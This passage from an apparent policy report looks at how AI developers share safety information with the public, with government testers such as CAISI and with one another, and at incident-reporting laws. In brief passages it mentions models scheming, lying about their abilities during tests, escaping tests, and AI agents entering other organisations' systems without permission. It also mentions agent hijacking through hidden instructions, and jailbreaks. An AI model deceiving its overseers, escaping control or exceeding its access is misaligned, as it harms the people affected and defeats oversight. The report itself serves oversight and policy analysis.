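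- the expected level of capability, and whether it will approach a risk threshold
- how the company will monitor progress and risks during training
- the location, ownership, energy source and size of the computing cluster
- security measures
- who will evaluate the model, with what resources and for how long

Belfield argues that disclosure would take companies little effort because they already have all this information. Outsiders could also check the items against each other. For example, if a company planned to use an enormous amount of computation but predicted a modest model, an official would have good reason to ask why. Dates would let government testers schedule staff in advance, although rivals could use them to adjust their own releases.

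If developers recorded these forecasts before training and then published what they found, a standards committee could also see how often the forecasts were right. It would need to know this before writing a rule that relied on them.

Belfield's proposal for the training period is less detailed. The company would explain beforehand how it will watch for unexpected abilities, since nobody can predict exactly what a large training run will produce. Pistillo and Stix want developers to tell a safety institute about a precursory capability, meaning one that a dangerous capability builds on, as soon as an internal evaluation detects it and before the model's release. They compare a dangerous capability to burgling a vault, which requires picking locks and, before that, handling tools. Their AI example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Early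 precursors include the ability to reason about human oversight, and a later one is the model lying about its abilities during a test.

Pistillo and Stix think developers usually shared such information too late to be useful. They note that OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish its system card, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, until August. Some researchers had advised developers to wait until release before sharing details, in case news of a new capability drove competitors to cut corners. Pistillo and Stix reply that an institute can keep the information confidential.

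That deals with the race but not with false alarms. A precursor is necessary for the dangerous capability but may be far from sufficient. One of the earliest signs on their scheming list is that a model can reason about itself, and an institute would learn very little from that. Developers would send many useless notices unless somebody first worked out which precursors warrant one. This is a good reason to adopt Pistillo's proposal for a standard list.

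Anthropic's 2026 publications cover more than a system card issued at release, but they come later than either proposal would require. Its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, cover threats and safeguards as well as capabilities. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in the August edition the company disclosed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which it had no plans to release. A system card tied to release might therefore never have appeared.

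However, the report publicly disclosed a model that already existed, rather than giving notice before training. Its coverage also stopped on 15 July, about a month before publication. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, commented that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Anthropic's nearest equivalent to advance disclosure is its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for its safety work but does not announce training runs.

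The event that triggers disclosure also matters. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, as quoted by gentic.news, required that when the company "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model, it publish a discussion of how the model changed its risk analysis. Critics alleged that Anthropic broke this rule when it gave outside partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. Whether it did depends on whether giving selected partners access counts as public deployment. A rule triggered by the first use outside the development team would avoid that argument and also cover models that a company uses only internally.

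### One trial at every level

A trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology produces information for all five audiences. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups, 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI group used leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

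The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance (P = 0.759). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but this fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could have been anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

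These results are for mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading them as a worst-case estimate. According to *Review of the CB risk determination*, Anthropic now treats several newer models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical and biological weapons.

Anyone writing a standard for such trials can learn a lot just from the design, sample size, statistical plan and analysis code that Hong and colleagues published. They planned for about 75 people per group, assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Far fewer succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual approximate formula, a trial would need about 350 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. A committee that copied the original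 sample size would repeat the problem. It might do better to require researchers to score each step, since the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

They could also describe the tasks openly because they had chosen harmless substitutes, including a virus that does not cause disease. They do not list the participants' conversations with the models among the materials they made available. If a developer ran a similar trial on an unreleased model, with tasks closer to a real weapon, it would have to keep the tasks back too. It could divide the material like this:

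| Audience | What it would receive |
|---|---|
| Public | Design, sample size, statistical method, overall results and a summary of what is missing |
| Standards committee | Advice on choosing harmless substitute tasks and scoring them, and an account of which measures failed |
| Vetted experts | The tasks and a selection of transcripts, without participants' names |
| Government testing centre | All the tasks and transcripts, for comparison with other developers' trials |
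| Classified setting | The results for each step, for comparison with intelligence on what stops real attackers |

The experts need transcripts because a success rate doesn't show why people failed. In the 2025 trial, participants could get step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but on another task the models often gave them incorrect information. Other participants may have asked poor questions. The difference should matter to a standard-setter, because a better model could correct the information, while people may ask better questions as they get used to AI. The experts could report their conclusion to the committee without sharing the transcripts.

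Officials could also issue a short public statement based on the comparison with intelligence. If they found that AI helped most with a step that real attackers already manage easily, they could say so without identifying the step.

### Who checks what a developer withholds

A developer could hide an embarrassing result by claiming it is too dangerous to share. The best available check is to have an independent reader see the full text and say publicly whether the redactions are fair.

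Anthropic (2025) gave two grounds for redacting passages from its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models: a passage would directly increase the risk of misuse, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify doing so. Anthropic showed the removed text to an internal review team and to METR, and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2025) found them justified on balance.

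In February 2026, Anthropic used the same two grounds to justify redactions in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) again received an unredacted version. Anthropic redacted five passages this time, according to METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026), and also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

A reader who checks only a report's redactions can miss a serious problem. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report cited the results of a staff survey to support its claim that models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too crude to show much about the risk. No redaction had hidden these flaws. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's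 release. Reviewers therefore need access to the underlying data and the freedom to publish disagreements. METR had enough of both to tell the public that Anthropic's case was inadequate.

The larger gap is that a developer may not invite any outside reviewers. thezvi noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 report but had not done so. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 tests agreed that the model probably could not replace the specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. But they were highly concerned that Anthropic had apparently not asked a third party to check this, especially as the decision relied heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts. They recommended giving an assessor all the non-public data and answers to follow-up questions, and letting the assessor publish a conclusion.

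Even well-informed reviewers can't assess a result they haven't been told about. Hong and colleagues reduced the risk of results going unreported by publicly registering their trial before it began, so people would have noticed if the results had never appeared. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security then assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. The arrangement was not fully independent of industry, because the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund the trial and had a representative on the board. Early registration would also work for developers' own trials. A company that doesn't want to reveal a test publicly could register it with a government testing centre, which would then know to expect a result and could ask for it.

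## Sharing with government through testing agreements and consortia

A developer that wants to register a sensitive test with the government needs an office that can receive it in confidence. American developers can formally arrange this by signing a testing agreement with CAISI (CAISSI since autumn 2026), which gives the centre access to particular models, or by joining a research consortium that NIST runs for several hundred organisations. Both options are voluntary and suit different kinds of knowledge.

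### How a testing agreement works

The first two agreements date from August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding under which the AI Safety Institute would receive their major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research together how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

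In May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect Secretary Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The announcement does not identify the terms that changed. It also doesn't mention Meta or Amazon, so the conclusion in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that every major American frontier laboratory now took part is true only if that group is defined narrowly.

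Under an MOU, CAISI gets privileged access to models before and after deployment, and a waiver of the terms of service that normally forbid users to attack a model's safeguards, according to slides for an advisory committee (NIST, 2026). Developers also frequently supply versions with some or all safeguards removed. If an ordinary model refuses to help with a dangerous task, the tester learns that the safeguard worked but not what the model could have done without it. With both versions, CAISI can measure the model's ability and the strength of its safeguards separately.

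CAISI then runs the tests, often with other agencies. It uses automated tests for general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. For cyber, chemical and biological risks, it draws on the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. The other members come from the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Through the taskforce, developers get some access to government knowledge of real threats, which, as the Frontier Model Forum pointed out, no company has. The current agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which goes beyond the unclassified evaluations that Lutnick asked the centre to lead in 2025.

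CAISI shares its results with the developer in confidence, so that the developer can improve its safeguards and both can develop better tests. But one of the taskforce's goals is to distribute findings to national security partners for use in their own work. A weakness CAISI finds in a developer's model may therefore reach agencies such as the NSA, which conducts both offensive and defensive operations. NIST's public descriptions of the agreements mention no limit on how those agencies may use the information.

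Very little then reaches the public. In late 2024 the centre and its British counterpart published joint reports on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The two model assessments listed in NIST's March 2026 slides were both of systems from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In June, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal story, reported that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to halt its public assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order. The White House also had CAISI take down the announcement of the May agreements. Removing the announcement did not by itself cancel the agreements, and CAISI was still testing models internally, but standards committees could no longer learn from the results.

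### What the tests have changed

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The number is difficult to interpret because NIST did not break it down by company or model, and it includes evaluations done after release. It also does not show how many evaluations found problems or how many of those problems developers fixed.

Most public evidence of fixes comes from the companies. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. At about the same time, Anthropic reported that tests by the American and British centres had exposed a weakness that led it to restructure part of its safeguards instead of patching a single fault. Both companies had already tested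 the systems themselves, so these cases show what an outside tester can contribute. But companies have little reason to publicise findings that they ignored or could not fix, so the two cases don't indicate how often testing leads to a change.

More recent documents credit CAISI with less. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) noted that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that it or the companies preferred to keep confidential, especially now that it can test in classified settings. Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened or CAISI found none.

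A better test that everyone can use is worth much more to a standard-setter than a fix to one company's product. The closest thing to a traceable example is CAISI's work on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page to make an AI agent that reads it work for the attacker. CAISI built a test environment that imitates an office suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. In January 2025 it published a technical post on its first experiments and released its improved test code for anyone to use. It later built an automated system that searches for stronger attacks, because it had found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand an attacker who adapts. CAISI then asked the public about securing AI agents and received about 400 submissions. By March 2026 it was planning guidelines on the subject.

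CAISI's own experiments led to a published method and may well shape a guideline, but nothing in this sequence shows that CAISI drew on a confidential finding from a developer's unreleased model. It could have done the early experiments on commercially available models. The MOUs do provide for using such findings, since one stated purpose of sharing results is to develop evaluation methods. CAISI's staff presumably also apply what they learn when they draft guidelines such as NIST AI 800-2 on automated evaluations. However, no guideline from NIST or CAISI can be publicly traced to a particular finding under a testing agreement.

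When CAISI publishes a guideline, it could mark the recommendations that rest partly on confidential tests and say how many developers' models it tested, without naming the developers. Readers could then see, for example, that a warning about misleading scores drew on tests of four companies' models, and the companies would have some evidence that their cooperation had been useful.

### The NIST consortium

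The consortium is open to many more organisations than the testing agreements are. NIST launched it in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and by March 2026 it had more than 290 members. On 29 May 2026 NIST announced that the consortium would become the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, with a wider research programme. Companies, universities and non-profits can apply at any time by sending a letter of interest, and joining is free, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the official notice. Existing members don't need to reapply, though NIST may ask them to amend their agreements to match the new direction.

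Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside organisation. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities but may not pay the outside party. When NIST first invited applications in 2023, it asked organisations to offer contributions such as technical expertise, data, models, products and space for joint work. According to NIST's slides, the centre's research agreements in general give it access to private benchmarks and to proprietary data on how AI is spreading, and permission to share benchmarks that it has improved. Its partners under such agreements include METR, RAND, Scale AI and SecureBio, which all build or run tests.

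The new programme covers thirteen areas, from agriculture and forensic science to chemical and biological risks, the monitoring of models after deployment, and evaluation methods. NIST may set up separate groups for national-security research and alone decides who joins them. Members of those groups will have to meet extra security requirements, which NIST planned to settle after the consortium's launch. Separate groups make sense because a developer cannot rely on 290 organisations to keep information confidential. Developers can share an improved statistical method or an account of why a benchmark failed in the open part of the consortium, but they should share a finding about a biological threat model only in a restricted group or under a testing agreement.

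The consortium's output so far is harder to assess than its membership. Its products include a voluntary reporting template. A common template can make developers' reports easier to compare, and developers can agree on one without revealing their findings to other members. It is less useful for obtaining knowledge that a developer would rather keep private, because a company can leave a field blank or not fill in the form at all. Wang and colleagues found no sign that companies were using the consortium to pass on such knowledge. NIST could show whether they are by publishing a yearly list of what each member contributed, with a short description of anything confidential.

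### What the law protects

Suppose a developer gives CAISI an unreleased model and an internal memo about a biological test that failed. CAISI runs its own tests and writes a report. A journalist then requests both documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires federal agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. The law treats the memo and the report quite differently.

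The memo is fairly safe from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), whose fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", including a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether information can be confidential without that assurance, so a developer should get one in writing before sending anything. The Trade Secrets Act separately makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority.

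The report is less protected from disclosure because CAISI wrote it. Courts have generally held that information an agency generates itself is not obtained "from a person", although passages that would reveal the developer's own data can still be exempt. CAISI's score for the model could therefore fall outside the fourth exemption even though the developer considers it highly sensitive. The agency might withhold a draft as part of its internal deliberations, or classify the report if its release would harm national security, but the developer controls neither decision.

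A CRADA gives the developer better protection. The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act, which authorizes these agreements, bars the government from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from a partner during the work. The laboratory may also protect new information produced by the research for up to five years, if that information would have counted as confidential had it come from the partner. This partly fills the gap that the fourth exemption leaves for CAISI's report. However, this protection is optional, and although five years is probably long enough for most commercial secrets in AI, it may be too short for a finding about a biological weapon.

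It isn't clear whether testing agreements carry this protection. NIST lists MOUs and CRADAs as different kinds of agreement, and does not specify in its public announcements which statute covers the data developers provide for testing. A developer could reasonably ask CAISI to put the testing under a CRADA or to write equivalent terms into the MOU. NIST has warned that it will not treat anything in a letter of interest as proprietary, so organisations applying to the consortium should keep confidential findings out of the letter and share them only after signing the agreement.

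The third law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the technical signs of an attack or a method of defeating a security control, and "defensive measures" against them. If a company shares these with the government under the Act's procedures, agencies must withhold them from FOIA requests, and the company does not waive its trade-secret rights. The Act also shields companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, limits regulators' use of the information against them, and exempts them from antitrust law when they exchange it with one another. These protections are much stronger than the others, and they address several of the legal fears that discourage developers from sharing.

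| Law | What it protects | Main gaps for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| FOIA, fourth exemption | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the company | May not cover results that the government produces |
| Stevenson-Wydler Act | A partner's confidential information under a CRADA, and some new results for up to five years | Protection of new results is optional; an MOU may not qualify |
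| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Cyber threat indicators and defensive measures | Does not fit most biological, chemical or loss-of-control findings; temporary |

The Act's main limitation is its subject matter. Its definitions easily cover a stolen password or malicious code, but they poorly fit a trick that makes a model give dangerous laboratory advice, because nobody has broken into a computer system. They barely fit the failed biological test in the memo. Congress could extend the same protections to defined categories of AI safety information, such as failed safeguards and dangerous capabilities.

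The Act is also temporary. Its original term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since passed short extensions, one of which ran to 30 September 2026. The government was still relying on the Act on 30 October to withhold records about AI testing, but it could have done so even if the Act had lapsed, because the records dated from before the deadline and the Act continues to protect information that companies shared while it was in force. A developer that intends to rely on the Act for new information should first check that it is still in force.

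Congress and private plaintiffs may still be able to obtain information that these laws protect. FOIA's exemptions do not authorize agencies to withhold records from Congress. A plaintiff who sues the developer can demand the developer's own copy of the failed test, even if the government's copy is protected. The developer may be able to get a court order that keeps the document from the public, but the plaintiff's lawyers will still read it.

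### A testing framework that the public cannot read

CAISI had to stop publishing because of an executive order that also created a second testing arrangement and has strained trust in the first. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to set up a voluntary system for reviewing the most capable models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes how the process should work. The NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and NIST build a classified benchmark. If a model meets the benchmark's threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The agencies also help to choose the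 "trusted partners" who get early access. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

On paper, the new system addresses developers' worries about confidentiality. The order calls for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* describes these protections as critical for developers that want to stop their models from spreading further. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the framework was supposed to spell out the terms, including the rules on nondisclosure.

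Outsiders cannot check whether it does, because the administration did not publish the framework, which a White House official said was complete by the 1 August deadline. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish it, and that only a select group of potential participants would know the details. It was unclear how much even those companies knew. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft, whereas Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the firms had not seen details before a briefing on 4 August. Both reports can be true if the companies had commented on an early draft but had not seen the final text. Semafor also pointed out that any developer that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to opt in without having read the terms.

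CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the non-profit asked in August for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind it, then sued four federal bodies on 1 September.

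The government replied on 30 October by refusing to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an account of the letter on a website that covers AI lawsuits, reports that officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal. The letter came with an index describing each record:

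- a seven-page document entitled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026
- a seven-page draft executive order on AI security from May, which the government cited as the record covering its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI laboratories, sent between 25 June and 17 September, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model

Despite its redactions, the last item shows that officials were approving partners more than five weeks before they finished the framework, so the system was probably working in some form before its written rules existed. The government said it had derived the partner lists from confidential customer lists, and withheld the messages on grounds of national security, commercial confidentiality and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act.

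Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Company customer lists are normally confidential, and publishing a benchmark for dangerous capabilities could help developers train models to stay just below the threshold. The case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. The framework presumably sets out who gives access to whom, for how long and under what duties of confidence, and NIST outlined similar terms publicly in 2024 without any evident harm.

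The government cites three legal grounds for withholding the framework: national security, the 2015 Act, and the FOIA exemption for internal deliberations and privileged communications. It is not obvious how a policy document would count as a cyber threat indicator under the Act. Courts usually refuse to let an agency treat a final policy that it applies as deliberation, although the privilege for communications with the president is broader. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds in the documents it reviewed. The framework's text was still not public as of early November.

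CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met six companies on 3 December to discuss the separate accord that technology executives had reached with Trump in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These commitments concern what companies check for themselves and do not affect the secret framework.

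For standard-setters, the classified benchmark is a more lasting problem than the unpublished document. NIST is helping to decide which capabilities make a model dangerous enough to review, and every committee writing a frontier testing standard will have to answer the same question. If the answer stays classified, NIST's staff can't share it with those committees. The government could reduce this problem by publishing the kinds of capability the benchmark covers while keeping the questions and the threshold secret.

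### Who the testers answer to

A developer that hands over an unprotected model and a list of its own failures has to trust the people who receive them. CAISI earned some of that trust: Transformer described the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and OpenAI publicly asked the government to give it more resources and responsibilities. But the centre has no permanent basis in law. Although some members of Congress have drafted bills to provide one, none had passed when the May agreements were signed, so the administration could reorganise the centre largely as it liked.

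In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models, and officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to the company. His successor resigned in July, leaving the centre without a permanent head.

The planned transfer of three senior officials suggests that control was moving to the White House. According to CNA, the three were to answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, both of whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Neither CNA's report nor the anonymous accounts that followed in November show that anyone altered a test result.

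Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might now tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The second view has some merit, because the centre had been easy to ignore. Transformer reported that the centre was only marginally involved in the administration's decisions to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. CAISI's staff appear to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but their work seems to have had little influence on the decision.

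That episode could discourage developers from sharing, whichever view of the White House's role is correct. A company might accept a delay if careful testing showed that its model was dangerous, but it has much less reason to cooperate if officials with other concerns can block the model whatever the testers find. The risk is greater for a company already in conflict with the administration, since the people handling the dispute may also see its test results. It would help to set written limits on who may receive a developer's findings and for what purposes, and to require the centre's technical staff to sign off on its conclusions before any political appointee sees them.

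CAISI's budget of $10 million a year also limits it. The Associated Press put that at about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget, while Transformer estimated that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding estimates may differ because they use different years or count different spending.

The UK institute also has no power to regulate, so its legal position doesn't explain why developers credit it with more findings. It has more staff and works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and other British agencies, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. A testing body can therefore have close links to the head of government and still do useful work and let developers report its findings. The British and American centres have an agreement to share research and model testing,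 and an American developer can work with both. CAISI could learn of a flaw from the UK institute as well as from its own tests, but the committees writing standards won't learn the lesson unless someone publishes it.

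## Sharing between developers and reporting incidents to authorities

A flaw that government testers find in one company's model may also exist in its rivals' models, but the testers report it in confidence to that company. Developers can warn each other directly through an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum runs. They may also have a legal duty to report serious incidents to an authority. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got into other organisations' systems without permission, and the existing reporting duties covered very little of what had happened.

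### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The participants in May 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of preparation with the companies' experts and lawyers, including some trial briefings. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), the Forum notified researchers doing similar work at the other companies.

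Members can share three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses that someone could exploit, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make CBRN weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously

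Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum kept the scope narrow on purpose. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it argues that a short list of serious risks lets it bring together the teams that actually build the defences. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, and only in nine ways:

- detecting threats and gathering intelligence about attackers
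- making models safer in development, for instance by generating training data that fixes a known gap
- preparing plans for responding to incidents
- designing evaluations
- improving safeguards
- doing safety research
- writing internal safety policies and compliance procedures
- monitoring for misuse or unauthorised access
- finding and fixing weaknesses in their own systems

Suppose one member finds a prompt that gets past several companies' protections against biological weapons. Another member may add the prompt to its tests and train its filters to catch it, but may not use it to persuade customers that a rival's product is unsafe, because marketing isn't on the list of permitted uses.

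These limits probably help keep the arrangement within antitrust law, since they don't allow members to exchange prices or product plans. Capabilities of concern are the most sensitive category, because a company that warns its rivals that an unreleased model is unusually good at hacking also reveals how far its research has got. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure antitrust compliance, but it hasn't publicly explained how. For example, it hasn't said whether a lawyer checks each contribution before the other members see it.

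None of the nine uses clearly covers sharing information with a standards committee. A member can use a rival's finding to write its own policies, but would presumably need further permission to take it to NIST or INCITS. But the Forum can prepare material for wider use. It has drawn on shared information to write guidance and build test datasets on dual-use prompts, questions that both a legitimate scientist and an attacker might ask.

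The Frontier Model Forum has reported encouraging results from information-sharing among its members, but with little detail. In February 2026, its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. By May, the Forum was crediting the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". These results are self-reported, and the Forum did not say how many findings were shared, which members contributed or what specifically improved, so outsiders can't tell how active the exchange is. The Forum could publish the typical time between one member reporting a jailbreak and the last member fixing it, which would reveal nothing useful to attackers.

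In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information on distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. The companies have a safety reason to cooperate, because the copies may lack the original's safeguards. They also have a commercial reason, since US officials had reportedly estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit. Because rivals share an interest in stopping a competitor that undercuts them all, their cooperation here is little evidence of whether they would share their own embarrassing failures.

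The exchange did not yet include government. In May the Frontier Model Forum was still exploring "appropriate information sharing with government partners", and hoped to bring in frontier developers that were not members. By late June its *FMF Information Sharing* page listed no newer update. In July, Hersman (2026) argued in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* for an "AI threat fusion center" to help developers and government share what they know.

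### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse with it. Information sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, and participants both give and receive information. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority that a particular event has occurred, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the event and repairing the damage.

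A single incident can call for response, reporting to an authority, and sharing with other developers. If a developer discovers that an agent has escaped a test and entered another company's server, the developer's staff first have to cut off the agent and contact that company. They may then have to notify an authority within a fixed number of days. Later they can explain to other developers which monitoring system missed the escape and how they fixed it.

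In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". A company therefore doesn't meet any legal duty it has to report an incident by telling other Forum members about it.

The Forum warns above all that an information-sharing arrangement should not accidentally trigger reporting duties. If telling a rival about a weakness could expose a company to regulatory scrutiny, its lawyers will advise it to say less. The Forum also warns against deadlines so short that companies have to explain an incident before they understand it, and against assuming that the authority receiving reports can act on them.

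### What developers must report

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's counterpart, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) does not cover the duty for general-purpose models.

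| Rules | What a developer must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same incidents as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts enough to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred |
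| EU, AI Act Article 55 | "Serious incidents" | The Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |

Both states also require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The American definition is narrow. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is one of four things:

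- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, unsupervised crimes such as cyberattacks, or a model evading control. The fourth kind of incident is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition.

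The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers more and sets deadlines by type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary (2025), the developer then sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and public databases, rather than rely only on what customers tell them.

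Since August 2025, the duty in Article 55 has applied to every provider with a model in this class, including those that have not signed the Code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not start enforcing it until 2 August 2026.

California and New York both require every frontier developer to report incidents, but they can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine for a first violation is the same in both states, but New York's rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

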